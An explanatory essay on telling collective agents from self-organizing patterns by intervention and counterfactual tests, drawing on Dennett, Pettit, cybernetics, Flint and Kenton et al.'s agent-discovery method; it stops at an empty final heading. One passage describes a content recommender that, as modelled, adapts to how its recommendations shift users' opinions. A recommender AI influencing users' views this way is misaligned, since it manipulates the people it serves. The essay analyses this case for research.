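# Intervention and Counterfactual Tests for Collective Agency

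## Why a group that looks purposeful may not be an agent

Collective agency is a group's capacity to have its own goals and act on them. People attribute it freely: a company wants to enter a market, a government intends to cut emissions, an ant colony is looking for a new nest. Some of these attributions may be literally true and others only convenient. Philosophers and scientists disagree about which are which, partly because groups often become orderly without anyone intending it. In a busy corridor, for example, people walking in opposite directions tend to form lanes simply because each person steps behind someone going the same way.

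Here, a collective agent is a group that has and pursues ends attributable to the group as a whole, not only to its members. A self-organizing pattern is order that arises in a whole from its parts' local reactions, without the whole pursuing an end. The two can look the same from outside. In an intervention test, researchers try to tell them apart by changing the group's circumstances and observing what it does. In a counterfactual test, they consider what it would have done had the circumstances been different.

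Watching a group is not always enough to tell whether its members are acting together. The philosopher John Searle imagined people scattered about a park who all run to a central shelter when it starts to rain. He then imagined the same people making the same movements as a dance troupe performing a piece set in that park. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* describes the sum of individual behaviour as the same in both cases, though only the dancers act together. Searle attributed the difference to the participants' having an intention of the form "we are doing this". The cases also differ in what would have happened if the rain had stopped halfway. The people running for shelter would presumably have slowed to a walk, while the dancers would have kept running to the end of the piece.

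### The intentional stance, for persons and for groups

Much of the debate about group agency starts from the work of the American philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished three ways of predicting what a thing will do. *Instrumentalism 2*, a set of teaching notes from Lancaster University, quotes his descriptions of them. We take the physical stance when we predict from the system's actual state and the laws of nature. We take the design stance when we rely on knowledge or assumptions about how the thing is designed, often without looking inside it. For example, we expect an alarm clock set for seven to ring at seven because that is what the dial is for. We take the intentional stance when we assume that the thing is rational.

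Dennett laid out the third strategy in his chapter "True Believers", which *Grokking the Intentional Stance* summarises at length. The predictor treats the system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want given its purpose, and predicts that it will do what best serves those wants given those beliefs. Dennett also made the much stronger claim that any system for which this strategy yields many reliable predictions really is a believer. The general position is called interpretivism, and it holds that a system is an agent if treating it as having beliefs and goals explains and predicts its behaviour well.

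To argue that such predictions pick out something real, Dennett compared an earthling, who predicts what people do from their beliefs and desires, with a Martian, who can chart every physical path to the same result. In the passage reproduced in Lancaster University's *The intentional stance*, he described patterns in human affairs that hold strongly, "absorbing physical perturbations and variations that might as well be considered random". For example, someone who means to get home for dinner will take the bus if the train fails. Dennett's claim was therefore already partly about what happens under disturbance, although he did not offer it as an experimental method.

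This definition does not mention a brain, and two books extended it to groups. Christian List and Philip Pettit, in *Group Agency* (2011), illustrated agency with a small robot that stands fallen objects upright. An onlooker can predict what the robot will do when somebody knocks an object over by supposing that it perceives which objects are lying down and wants them standing. List and Pettit held that suitably organized groups meet the same standard. Deborah Tollefsen, in *Groups as Agents* (2015), argued that interpreting a group extends the practice people use to make sense of one another. She had in mind corporations, governments and research teams, which have decision procedures and survive changes of membership.

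In *Groups as Agents*, her 2016 review of Tollefsen's book, Ritchie identifies two gaps. Tollefsen acknowledges that her case depends on interpretivism being true, but the book does not argue for interpretivism. It is also unclear who the interpreter is. Ordinary observers make mistakes and may read the same group differently, but the answer to whether Ford believes it should lower prices should not depend on who asks. Ritchie takes this as a reason to appeal to an idealized interpreter. An experimenter is not an idealized interpreter and has to choose which behaviour to record and where the group ends.

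### The charge that agency becomes too cheap

If a system counts as an agent whenever attributing beliefs and desires to it yields useful predictions, then any orderly crowd is a collective agent. A crowd leaving a stadium behaves much as if it wanted to empty the stands and believed that the open gates were the way to do it. Dennett himself allowed that one can take the intentional stance towards a thermostat, which closes its switch because it "wants" the room at 65 degrees and "perceives" that the room is colder. This standard would therefore not distinguish agents from self-organizing patterns.

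*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* sets out a stricter requirement for ascribing goals, called the unity condition. An animal seeks food in many different ways, in response to many different sensory inputs, and no single chemical explanation covers all and only those episodes. They have in common that the animal wants food and does what it thinks will provide it. Saying that the animal wants food therefore groups the facts in a way that a mechanistic description would miss. A simple thermostat is a much poorer candidate for having wants, because one short mechanical explanation covers everything it does. The condition extends fairly easily to groups, since ascribing an end to a crowd adds little if one short rule about its members already accounts for all the crowd's behaviour.

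List and Pettit's requirements of rationality are that a system's attitudes track the facts and are consistent with one another, and that its actions follow from those attitudes. A crowd that jams one gate while the next stands empty meets these requirements poorly if its supposed aim is to get out quickly. Tollefsen adds a requirement, taken from the philosopher Donald Davidson, that an agent produce language others can interpret. This would rule out crowds but also every ant colony, which seems too strict.

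Pettit (2023), in *Five elements of group agency*, gives the fullest version of the reply that a group must meet demanding conditions to be an agent. He argues that if pursuing a purpose were enough, a sunflower that turns with the sun would be an agent. An agent must keep pursuing its goal across circumstances that vary more than the angle of the sun does, and adjust its behaviour according to how it represents each situation. Pettit calls this purposive flexibility. An agent that has it can still make mistakes. For example, a robot may misjudge where a bottle is in bad light, or knock a glass off the edge of the table. The agent has to be reliable only under normal conditions, so a single failure in a test would not show that a group lacks a goal.

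Pettit's main example is a group of strangers on a beach who see a child in danger in the water and form a human chain to reach the child. They act together and on purpose, but Pettit denies that they are a group agent. The group's organization does not settle what it would have done if there had been a life raft nearby, or if its members had been out hiking and the child had been on a crumbling cliff edge, and there may be no fact about what it would have done. One could only work out what plan such helpful individuals would probably come up with. A corporation, a church or a club has procedures for making new plans as circumstances change, and these persist when members leave. There is therefore a fact about what it would do, at least within the range of situations it is organized to handle.

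Pettit sets further conditions for groups of human beings. The members must knowingly play the parts that the group requires of them, even if unwillingly, and the group must have a voice through which it can make and honour commitments. Ant colonies and beehives meet neither condition, but he counts them as agents of another kind, which he calls organic. Their members behave more or less mechanically, like the cells of a body, and together they keep the colony going as nest sites, food sources and enemies change. On Pettit's view, a group that arises from local reactions, as self-organizing patterns do, can therefore still be an agent if the whole pursues an end across changing circumstances.

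### When the members explain everything

A demanding definition still leaves open whether the group adds anything to its members. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the worry that if the members' attitudes wholly explain a group's rational behaviour, there is no longer a reason to credit the group with a mind. Pettit's answer in earlier work draws on the discursive dilemma, a puzzle about voting. In the encyclopedia's version, three colleagues must decide whether to take the train from the airport, and they agree to board only if it is safe enough, quick enough and scenic enough. Colleague A finds the train too slow, B finds it unsafe and C finds the view too dull, but each is satisfied on the other two conditions. All three would therefore vote against boarding. Yet two of the three are satisfied on each condition, so the majority judgments on the conditions together favour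 boarding.

If the group votes on each condition and then draws the conclusion, it boards a train that none of its members thinks it should board. Pettit concludes that a group with such a procedure can hold a judgment that is not a summary of its members' judgments. The encyclopedia also records the objection that the procedure may work only because each colleague intends the group to be consistent. In that case, a wider account of the members' intentions explains the result.

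Lars Moen denies that ascribing agency to groups helps anyone predict or explain their behaviour, and argues that List and Pettit underrate strategic interaction between members. The train case shows how such interaction could matter. A wants to stay off the train because it is slow, and will lose if everyone votes sincerely. But if A also votes "no" on safety, the majority on safety flips and the group stays off. An observer who knows what A wants and that A is willing to vote tactically will predict this outcome, while one who looks only at the group's past judgments may not. This does not refute group agency in general, since some procedures and some memberships leave little room for tactics. But an account of the group has to be compared with a good account of its members, not merely with chance.

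### Two offices that look the same

A constructed example shows what observation can miss. Two offices each have ten workers, ten windows and no air conditioning. On mild days both rooms are at 20 degrees at noon and the windows stay shut. On hot days both rooms reach 26 degrees at noon, the windows open, and by three o'clock the rooms are back at 20. An observer who logs temperatures and window positions for a year will have identical records for the two offices, and might say that each office keeps its room at 20 degrees.

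In one office, each worker opens the nearest window when they feel hot. In another, the workers have agreed to protect a collection of orchids, and they open the windows whenever a thermometer beside the plants rises above 22°C. Every worker is then given a desk fan, which cools the skin but not the room. On the next hot day, the workers in the first office feel comfortable and leave the windows shut, so the room stays at 26°C. The workers in the second office still open the windows when the thermometer passes 22°C. Without the fans, the workers in both offices feel warmer as the room heats up, so no amount of watching would reveal whether they open the windows because of how they feel or because of the room's temperature.

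A structural causal model makes this precise. It has a set of variables and, for each variable it explains, a function that determines the variable's value from its direct causes. Background factors, such as the weather here, are set outside the model. Let *T* be the noon temperature, *F* the temperature the workers feel, *W* the state of the windows (1 for open, 0 for shut) and *R* the room's temperature at three o'clock. In both offices, *F* = *T* and *R* = *T* − 6*W*. *W* is 1 when *F* is above 22 in the first office and when *T* is above 22 in the second.

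A diagram of the first office would have arrows from noon temperature to felt warmth, from felt warmth to windows, and from windows to afternoon temperature. A fourth arrow would run directly from noon temperature to afternoon temperature. In the diagram of the second office, the arrow into windows would start at noon temperature instead of felt warmth. Felt warmth would still have an arrow coming in from noon temperature but none going out.

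An intervention sets a variable's value from outside, whereas an observation records the value it takes by itself. The usual notation for an intervention is Judea Pearl's do-operator. The expression do(*F* = 20) replaces the function that normally determines *F* with the value 20 and leaves all the other functions unchanged. Suppose half the days are hot. On days when an observer of the first office finds *F* = 20, the weather is mild and *R* is 20. Under do(*F* = 20), with fans running every day, *R* is 20 on mild days and 26 on hot ones, an average of 23. In the second office, *R* is 20 whether *F* = 20 is observed or set.

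A counterfactual is about how a particular past occasion would have gone if something had been different. Suppose yesterday was hot and the windows opened. What would the thermometer have shown at three o'clock if the fans had been on? To answer, we infer the background conditions (a noon temperature of 26) from what actually happened, change *F* to 20, and recalculate. The thermometer would have shown 26 degrees in the first office and 20 in the second. Pettit's question about the life raft has this form. His claim about the beach group amounts to saying that there is no function belonging to the group from which to calculate the answer.

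The fans change the value of a variable without changing how the room works. A mechanism intervention makes a lasting change in how one variable depends on others, and the system has a chance to adapt to it. Suppose the landlord installs a hot exhaust duct outside the windows, so that opening them now heats the room and *R* = *T* + 6*W*. On the first hot afternoon both rooms reach 32 degrees. After a few such days both offices will probably keep their windows shut, the second to protect the orchids and the first because every worker has learned that an open window makes the heat worse. Each worker's private reason to adapt leads to the same behavior as the group's supposed goal, so this lasting change fails to distinguish the two offices, which the fans distinguished at once.

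The fans would not settle the matter on their own either. A thermostat that opened and closed the windows by motor would respond as the second office does, and so would ten workers following the orders of one manager who loved orchids. Each test rules out some rival explanations but not others. An experimenter can push a group out of its usual state and see whether it returns, block its usual route to a result, or change what its actions bring about. Which of these interventions, and in what combination, would distinguish a collective agent from a self-organizing pattern?

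## Three kinds of response to disturbance

Philosophers and engineers have often proposed that a real agent keeps pursuing its goal when circumstances change, though most of them were thinking of torpedoes, cats and marbles rather than groups. Circumstances can change in at least three ways, and even very simple systems cope with some of them.

List and Pettit's robot, which sets fallen objects upright, can illustrate all three. Pettit describes it as having receptors that continually scan the table top, wheels for moving, a mechanism for grasping and levers for lifting. It adjusts its movements to each object's size, shape, distance and direction. Suppose it has just stood a bottle up and someone knocks the bottle over again. If the robot stands the bottle up once more, this is return after disturbance, in which a system goes back to the same state after being pushed away from it. The experimenter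 changes only the state, not the surroundings or the way the system works.

Suppose someone puts a box between the robot and the bottle, and the robot drives round it. This is change of means, in which a system reaches the same end by another route when the usual one is blocked. The end has to stay the same, and at least one other route has to stay open, or the experimenter would learn nothing from a failure.

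Finally, suppose someone crosses the wires to the levers, so that the command that used to lift the bottle now presses it down. Adaptation to changed consequences means that a system changes its policy, the rule by which it turns observations into actions, because its actions now have different effects. The robot would have to learn to send the opposite command while keeping the same end, and the experimenter must leave the wires crossed long enough for it to learn this. Pettit's description does not settle whether the robot could do so, because a robot with a fixed program could have all the receptors and levers he mentions and still keep pressing the bottle down.

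### Purpose as feedback

*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) gave the proposal its best-known engineering form. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the essay grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build an anti-aircraft predictor, a device meant to forecast where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it.

The essay classifies an object's behaviour by its inputs and outputs and ignores the object's internal structure. Behaviour is purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a final condition, in which the object reaches a definite correlation in time or space with another object or event. A clock's behaviour is not purposeful, even though somebody designed the clock for a purpose, because its movement has no final condition. A target-seeking torpedo behaves purposefully because it is controlled by negative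 feedback, in which the error that remains at each moment determines the next correction.

When the torpedo has an error *e*, its feedback steering applies a correction of −*ke*, where *k* is how strongly it reacts. If each unit of correction changes the error by *a* units, the new error is *e* − *ake*, or (1 − *ak*)*e*. With *a* = 1 and *k* = 0.5, an error of 8 shrinks to 4, then 2, then 1. If a wave knocks the torpedo off course, the steering reduces the new error in the same way, so the torpedo passes the test of return after disturbance.

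With *k* = 2.5 the steering overcorrects, and the error goes from 8 to −12, then 18, then −27. Rosenblueth and colleagues compared this kind of failure to what happens in patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps control movement. When such a patient carries a glass of water to their mouth, the hand swings more and more widely until the water spills.

Suppose instead that a mechanic connects the rudder the wrong way round, so that *a* = −1. With *k* back at 0.5, the error grows from 8 to 12, 18 and 27. The further off course the torpedo is, the more it turns away from the ship. To recover, it would have to reverse the sign of *k*, and nothing in the feedback loop does that. Negative feedback therefore returns a system to its goal after a disturbance, but does not adapt the system when its actions start to have different effects.

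The essay also ranks purposeful behaviour by how much prediction it involves. An amoeba follows the source it reacts to, but a cat runs towards where the mouse will be. Throwing a stone at a moving target takes a further order of prediction, since the thrower must also foresee the stone's path. An experimenter can reveal these differences by moving the goal during the pursuit. But prediction does not solve the problem of the rudder, because a torpedo could compute a perfect interception course and still steer the wrong way.

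The timing of a disturbance can also change the result. Rosenblueth and colleagues noted that a snake may strike at a frog too fast to correct its movement by sight. The snake can adjust its aim if the frog moves before the strike, but it misses if the frog moves during the strike. The snake therefore looks purposeful or rigid depending on when the experimenter intervenes, and the same could be true of a committee that meets once a month.

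The philosopher Israel Scheffler pointed out in 1959 that a cat may crouch in front of a mousehole when there is no mouse inside. This is another difficulty for the view that purpose is a matter of feedback from a goal, because the cat is surely waiting for a mouse, yet there is no mouse for its behaviour to be correlated with. Whether a system reaches its supposed goal is therefore weaker evidence of purpose than how its behaviour changes when the signs of that goal change. An experimenter could make scratching noises behind the next hole along and see whether the cat moves.

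### Persistence and plasticity

Philosophers writing after the Second World War paid less attention to machinery and more to what would have happened otherwise. Gerd Sommerhoff made this explicit in *Analytical Biology* (1950). Suppose a hawk catches a rabbit that swerved left. For Sommerhoff, the hawk's dive was directed at the rabbit only if the hawk would also have turned to match a range of other swerves. Each swerve affects where the rabbit will be and, because the hawk sees it, where the hawk will be. These two positions have to match across the whole range of swerves. A hawk that dived blindly and happened to land on the rabbit would fail this requirement, even though its dive might look exactly the same.

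R. B. Braithwaite, in *Scientific Explanation* (1953), called a system's behaviour plastic if it would reach a given goal under more than one set of surrounding conditions. Plasticity can then come in degrees, depending on how many such sets there are, but even a falling stone has some, because it reaches the ground from any window it is dropped from.

Ernest Nagel, an American philosopher of science, combined plasticity with persistence. A system is plastic if it can reach its goal by alternative paths or from different starting positions. It is persistent if changes within it compensate for disturbances that would otherwise take it away from the goal. One of his examples was body temperature. When a person gets cold, the blood vessels in the skin narrow and the muscles shiver, which keeps the body at about 37°C.

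Persistence is close to return after disturbance, but plasticity covers two different abilities. One is reaching a goal from many starting positions, which even a ball rolling to the bottom of a slope can do. The other is change of means, which is reaching the goal by another path when the usual one is closed. Many systems with the first ability lack the second, so a researcher who reports that a group is plastic should say which one it showed.

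The biologist Daniel McShea revived both terms in "Upper-directed systems" (2012). In his usage, persistence is a tendency to return to a trajectory after a disturbance, and plasticity is a tendency to find that trajectory from different starting points. He also explained that quite simple things can behave this way because a larger structure surrounds them and directs them wherever they are. For example, a bacterium swims towards food through a chemical gradient much larger than itself. If something knocks the bacterium sideways, the gradient still guides it.

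McShea's explanation is a reason for caution when studying groups. People leaving a stadium may keep heading for the street, whichever seat they start from, because there are stairs and signs wherever they stand. In that case the order comes largely from the building, and there is no need to suppose that the crowd has a goal of its own.

### The ball in the bowl

A marble in a bowl is the standard counterexample to all such definitions. It rolls to the bottom from any point on the rim, so it is plastic in the weaker sense. If someone flicks it up the side, it rolls back, so it is also persistent. Similarly, a pendulum pushed aside swings until friction and air resistance bring it to rest where it hung before. Yet hardly anyone would say that a marble or a pendulum has a goal.

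Nagel replied in "Teleology Revisited" (1977) that the variables that control the outcome must be independent of each other. At any given moment, each must be able to take any value in its normal range, whatever values the others have. In a heated house, the relevant variables are the temperature of the room and the state of the furnace. Someone could override the switch so that the furnace burns in a hot room or stays off in a cold one. For a pendulum, they are its angle and the force pulling it back. That force is the weight of the bob multiplied by the sine of the angle, so the angle determines the force. The heating system therefore meets the requirement, but the pendulum and the marble do not.

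One difficulty is that a thermostat exists to make the furnace depend on the temperature. The two are independent only in the sense that somebody could break the connection. But somebody could also interfere with the pendulum, for example by holding a magnet near an iron bob. Nagel's distinction seems to rest on a real difference, which is that the furnace depends on the temperature through a replaceable part, while the force on the pendulum depends on its angle through the law of gravity. Replacing that part resembles an intervention in a structural causal model, which replaces one function and leaves the others unchanged.

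Nagel's requirement separates regulating mechanisms from simple physical equilibrium, but many regulating mechanisms are not agents. A toilet cistern, for example, refills to the same line after every flush, and a plumber can disconnect its float from its valve.

The requirement excludes even less when the system is a group, because a group nearly always has separate parts that could have behaved differently, whether or not the whole has a goal. If someone pushes a trolley across a busy corridor, for example, the lanes of walkers will probably break up and form again. Each walker could have stepped the other way whatever the rest were doing, so the walkers' directions are independent in Nagel's sense.

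### Optimizing systems

Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) asks what a computer program solving an optimization problem has in common with a team of people building a house, and answers that both are optimizing systems. Such a system tends to move towards a small set of configurations, the target configuration set, from anywhere in a larger set, the basin of attraction, and continues to do so when perturbed along the way. Flint did not try to exclude the ball from this definition. An optimizing system includes both the thing that changes and whatever changes it, so the house example includes the builders as well as the house.

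One of Flint's examples is a program that finds the square root of two. It starts from an estimate *x* = 1 and repeatedly changes *x* by a small amount in the direction that reduces (*x*² − 2)². The first step takes it to 1.004, and it eventually settles at about 1.414. If someone overwrites the estimate with 3 halfway through, it comes back down to 1.414.

Flint overstated the basin of attraction by including every number the variable can hold. If someone overwrites the estimate with −1, the program settles at about −1.414, the negative square root of two. With Flint's step size, an estimate of 30 leads to larger and larger values and never settles. An experimenter who tried only small positive changes would have missed both limits.

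Flint imagined a crew building a house in a sealed chamber with food, materials and a blueprint. If someone removes some of the walls at night, the crew puts them back the next day. By contrast, moving one of a set of rolling billiard balls changes where they come to rest, and a satellite pushed into a new orbit stays there. Neither is an optimizing system. Water stays inside a capped bottle, but a molecule placed outside has no tendency to go back in, so the bottle of water is not an optimizing system either.

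Flint described optimizing systems along three dimensions. Robustness is how many kinds of perturbation a system can absorb and how large they can be. Duality is how clearly the part that does the optimizing can be separated from the part it acts on. A robot moving a vase is highly dualistic, but a tree is not, since no part of a tree grows the rest. Retargetability, which other authors call redirectability, is whether a microscopic change can give the system a different target without making it less robust. A few changes to a robot's memory could make it take the vase somewhere else. A change that small generally won't make a ball roll to a different place, and changing the shape of a tree's leaves would require altering the genetic code in all its cells.

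The definition includes many things that nobody calls agents, because it does not require any part of the system to represent the target or learn about its surroundings. Flint accepted this, treating goal-directed agents as a subset of optimizing systems and giving the tree as an example outside that subset. A ball in a valley also counts as an optimizing system, though a weak one. Suppose we add a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom. If someone then builds a barrier across the slope, the robot can lift the ball over it. Flint described the difference between the system with the robot and the one without it as a matter of degree, with the robot making the system more robust.

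However, a single scale of robustness hides the difference between returning after a disturbance and changing means, and the two need different tests. A deeper bowl will return a marble after harder flicks, but no depth will get the marble over a wall. Flicks therefore test only for return, while a barrier can test for a change of means.

Retargetability looks more promising as a mark of agency, especially for groups. A crew given a different blueprint will build a different house, but a steward can also easily redirect a stadium crowd by unlocking one gate and locking another. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) raised the related objection that Flint's definition leaves open which part of the system is the agent and which is its environment. Retargetability may not help, because changing almost any variable in a causal model changes the probabilities of the outcomes.

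### Which response can separate agents from patterns

Marbles, pendulums, cisterns and lanes of walkers can all return to their earlier state after a disturbance, so a group's ability to do so doesn't show that it is an agent. The test is still useful because a group is unlikely to have the end in question if small disturbances repeatedly throw it off course. The disturbances must be ones the group could normally handle.

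A change of means is better evidence that something has ends, and William James argued for this criterion in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890). Iron filings move towards a magnet much as Romeo moves towards Juliet. If someone puts a card over the magnet, the filings stay pressed against it, whereas Romeo, finding a wall in his way, looks for a gate or climbs over. The example is persuasive partly because filings are easily stopped. Rainwater running down a hillside also has no ends, yet it flows round a fallen log and reaches the valley by another channel.

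An experimenter can make the test harder by leaving open only routes that first lead away from the goal, as when Romeo has to walk away from Juliet to reach the gate. Water will not take such a route, but a machine with a stored list of alternative routes might, so the experimenter would also need to block routes that its designer had not foreseen. Groups pose a further problem because their members are usually good at finding detours themselves. If a stadium gate is locked and everyone walks round to the next one, thousands of individual detours are enough to explain what the crowd does.

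Requiring adaptation to changed consequences excludes more systems. Kenton and colleagues turned this requirement into a formal definition, on which a system is an agent if it would change its policy once its actions began to have other effects. A firm that learns that its customers have become more sensitive to price will probably change what it charges. A rock that is the right size to block a pipe would not adapt if the pipe were wider. A thermostat also fails the test, because it would keep switching the heater on in a cold room even if somebody altered the heater to cool the room. The thermostat's designers would have built it differently had they known about the change, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent. Applying the test to a group therefore requires checking whether the group itself adapted or a manager rewrote its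 rules.

To pass, a group must adopt a new policy that serves its old end better than the old policy now would. A firm that reacts to the news about its customers by setting prices at random has changed its behaviour, but that is not enough. The experimenter must therefore say in advance what the end is supposed to be. Failure does not prove that a group lacks agency, since even a capable agent may not notice the change or may not have had time to learn from it.

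Some fairly simple machines pass. In the 1940s the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built the homeostat, a machine made of four connected units, each with a pivoting magnet. Whenever a magnet swung beyond set limits, a switch kept changing that unit's electrical settings at random until the magnets settled. When Ashby reversed one of the connections, the machine could find new settings that made it stable again. In the torpedo's terms, *a* had changed sign and the machine tried values of *k* until it found one that worked. Few people would say the homeostat had much of a mind, but unlike a marble or a thermostat, it changed its policy when the old one stopped working.

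Adaptation to changed consequences is therefore the best of the three responses for distinguishing agents, even very simple ones, from patterns that merely settle into place. It does not by itself show that the agent is the group, because the people in a self-organizing pattern are themselves agents who can each adapt. This is why the landlord's hot exhaust duct did not distinguish the two offices.

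A better intervention would change how the members' actions affect the group's supposed goal, but not how they affect each member. Suppose the landlord redirects the duct so that on a hot day, opening the windows cools the desks by 6 degrees but heats the corner with the orchids by 6. He makes the same change in the office without orchids, where the matching corner heats up instead. The workers in that office have no reason to stop opening their windows, since doing so still cools their desks. If the workers in the office with orchids have agreed to protect them, they will learn to keep the windows shut and sit through the afternoon at 26 degrees. Ten people who each responded only to their own warmth would not do that, although ten people who each happened to love orchids might.

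## Finding agents by changing what their actions bring about

The redirected duct works as a test only if the experimenter already suspects that one office is protecting its orchids. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton et al., 2022; journal version 2023) presents a procedure meant to work without such a suspicion. The experimenter starts with a list of variables and should learn which of them are decisions, what those decisions are for, and how many agents are making them. The procedure relies on Kenton and colleagues' idea that an agent would change its policy if its actions had different effects.

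### A mouse on the ice

The main example is a mouse in a row of three squares. The mouse starts in the middle and chooses left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on its chosen side with probability *p* = 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability *q* = 0.9 and otherwise on the left.

A mouse that chooses right gets the cheese 70% of the time. It either goes right and finds the cheese there (0.75 × 0.9 = 0.675) or slips to the left when the cheese is on the left (0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025). A mouse that chooses left succeeds only 30% of the time, so the best policy is to choose right. If the experimenter moves the cheese so that *q* is 0.1, the two success rates swap and the mouse should choose left.

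Changing the ice can have the same effect. With *p* = 0.25 the mouse usually ends up on the side it didn't choose, so it should choose left to reach cheese on the right. In general, the success rate for choosing right exceeds the rate for choosing left by (2*p* − 1)(2*q* − 1), which is 0.4 at the start. The test requires a change that makes a different policy best. If the experimenter changes both the ice and the cheese, the two reversals cancel and right is again better by 0.4. If the experimenter only lowers *q* to 0.6, right is still better by 0.1, so a mouse that keeps choosing right gives no evidence that it is indifferent to cheese.

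### Object-level and mechanism variables

The model of the mouse has three variables that Kenton and colleagues call object-level variables: which way the mouse chooses to go, where it ends up and whether it gets the cheese. Each has a mechanism variable, which determines how it depends on the variables that cause it. The mechanism for the mouse's choice is its policy, the mechanism for its position is the slipperiness *p*, and the mechanism for getting the cheese is *q*.

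Causal modelers usually assume that mechanisms do not depend on one another. For example, the physical law relating altitude to air temperature is the same in a flat country as in a mountainous one. An agent breaks this assumption because its policy is a mechanism that depends on other mechanisms. Kenton and colleagues therefore allow arrows between mechanism variables, and most of their procedure is finding and interpreting those arrows.

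Suppose the mouse runs once a day and learns only from earlier days. If the experimenter moves the cheese for a single day, the mouse goes right as usual and has a 30% chance of finding it. If the move is permanent, the mouse can learn to go left and get back to a 70% chance. Only the permanent change is a mechanism intervention. To identify the policy the mouse has learned, the experimenter has to watch many runs (strictly, infinitely many) after the mouse has finished learning.

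An appendix to the paper uses an example to show where the arrows between mechanisms come from. A program repeatedly pulls one of several levers and receives a payout. Its policy, meaning its rule for choosing a lever, depends in the second round on what happened in the first, which depended on how the levers pay. If the modeller leaves out the first round's individual results and treats the payout rule and the policy as the same two variables in both rounds, the model has an arrow from the payout rule to the policy. This arrow runs from consequences to choices, but it is shorthand for learning over many rounds, so it does not require the future to affect the past.

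### The system has to be able to find out

The mouse will adapt only if it is aware of the change, in the sense that the change reaches the system in a form its policy can respond to. This awareness does not have to be conscious. The mouse could become aware through repeated trials, since ten trips to the right would now yield about three pieces of cheese instead of seven. For people, being told about the change is often enough.

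Informing a group of a change is harder than informing a person. A shop assistant may notice that customers have become more sensitive to price, but if the committee that sets prices never hears about it, the firm's failure to respond shows only that it communicates badly. But if the only evidence that a group knew of a change is that it adapted, no failure to adapt can count against its being an agent. An experimenter should therefore have separate evidence that the group knew, such as minutes of a meeting where the committee discussed the new sales figures.

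Roman Leventov objected, in a response to Kenton and colleagues, that the division into daily events and lasting rules does not suit agents that reflect. A person can change policy because of a single event, and other people may anticipate this and plan for it. In the mouse model, that would mean an arrow from an object-level variable directly into a mechanism. The algorithm for finding arrows does not allow such an arrow and returns an error. Tom Everitt, a co-author of the paper, answered a similar worry from another reader by pointing to the repeated game with the levers, where the division follows from the rounds. This answer seems adequate for a mouse that runs once a day, but less so for a board of directors that rewrites its strategy halfway through a meeting.

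### Finding the arrows

To check whether one variable directly affects another, the experimenter holds everything else fixed, changes the first variable and sees whether the second changes. Kenton and colleagues call this leave-one-out causal discovery, and they apply it to every pair of variables, in both directions. With the ice held at *p* = 0.75, moving the cheese changes the mouse's policy, so there is an arrow from the cheese mechanism to the policy. With the cheese held at *q* = 0.9, reversing the ice also changes the policy, so there is an arrow from the ice as well. Forcing the mouse to go left every day does not change how slippery the floor is, so there is no arrow from the policy to the ice.

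The experimenter has to repeat the test with the fixed variables set to different values. If the cheese is equally likely to be on either side, the mouse has no reason to respond to the ice, so an experimenter who tested the ice only under that condition would miss the arrow.

This method can require many experiments. In the discussion under an online summary by Kenton and colleagues, Kenton estimated, without having considered it in detail, that the work grows with the square of the number of variables, which is roughly the number of pairs. An office with ten windows has ten window states and ten rules for opening them, which makes 20 variables and 380 ordered pairs. But ruling out a single arrow by the method as written would mean trying every combination of settings for the other 18 variables, or 262,144 combinations if each had only two settings. More efficient methods exist but need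 further assumptions, and somebody studying a real group would probably test only the few arrows in doubt.

### What the mouse wants for its own sake

The mouse's policy responds to both the ice and the cheese, but the mouse cares about the ice only because slipping affects whether it eats. To show this by experiment, Kenton and colleagues cut variables off from their effects.

Suppose a keeper gives the mouse cheese on half of all days, wherever it ends up, so that its position no longer affects whether it eats. If the experimenter then reverses the ice, the mouse has no reason to change its policy, so its position was only a means to the cheese. If the right-hand square were warm and the mouse liked warmth, it would still respond to the ice after the link between position and cheese was cut, and the experimenter would conclude that the mouse valued being in a particular position for its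 own sake. The experimenter does not need to cut any link to test whether the mouse values the cheese, because getting the cheese does not cause anything else in the model.

The experimenter also has to check that the mouse responds because of what its choice brings about. Suppose a trapdoor drops the mouse on a random side, whichever way it chooses. Moving the cheese should then have no effect on its policy, since going left and going right are equally useful.

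An arrow from a variable's mechanism to a policy is a terminal edge if it passes two checks. The policy must still respond to the mechanism when the variable is cut off from its own effects, and must stop responding when the choice is cut off from its effects. In the mouse example, the arrow from the cheese mechanism to the mouse's policy is terminal, but the arrow from the ice is not.

An online content recommender shows why the check on the choice matters. Everitt and colleagues proposed training such a system on clicks predicted from a model of each user's original opinions, so it would have no incentive to shift those opinions. But if the designers build the prediction formula from past clicks, the formula changes when people react differently to what they see. Nothing in the model depends on the predicted clicks, so the formula cannot be changing because of any effect they have, and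 the arrow into it is not terminal. The recommendation policy does respond to the formula because of such an effect, since predicted clicks are its goal. Kenton and colleagues concluded that, on this interpretation, the system adapts to how its recommendations change people's opinions, which was the influence the proposal was meant to prevent.

### Decisions, utilities and separate agents

Once the experimenter has the terminal edges, the only remaining step is to classify the variables. A variable is a decision if a terminal edge runs into its mechanism. It is a utility, meaning something an agent values for its own sake, if a terminal edge runs out of its mechanism. In the mouse example, the choice is a decision and getting the cheese is a utility. The mouse's position is neither, so it is a chance variable.

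Decisions and utilities belong to the same agent if terminal edges connect them, either directly or through other decisions and utilities. A program that makes two moves in succession towards one goal counts as a single agent because terminal edges run from its goal to both moves. If the edges form two unconnected clusters, there are two agents.

The procedure can also find that a system contains no agents. Kenton and colleagues considered a chain in which *X* causes *Y* and *Y* causes *Z*, but no mechanism responds to any other. The chain has no terminal edges, and therefore no decisions or utilities, so the result is an ordinary causal model. A group could produce the same result if every member follows a fixed rule regardless of the outcome. The group may still form elaborate patterns, but it makes no decisions of its own during the experiment.

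In the example of the offices, the procedure identifies a goal as well as determining whether there is an agent. If the experimenter treats the state of all the windows as one variable, there will be a terminal edge from the temperature of the corner in the office with orchids, and from the temperature of the desks in the other office. However, treating the windows as one variable assumes a single decision, which is part of what the test was supposed to settle.

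### What the correctness theorem assumes

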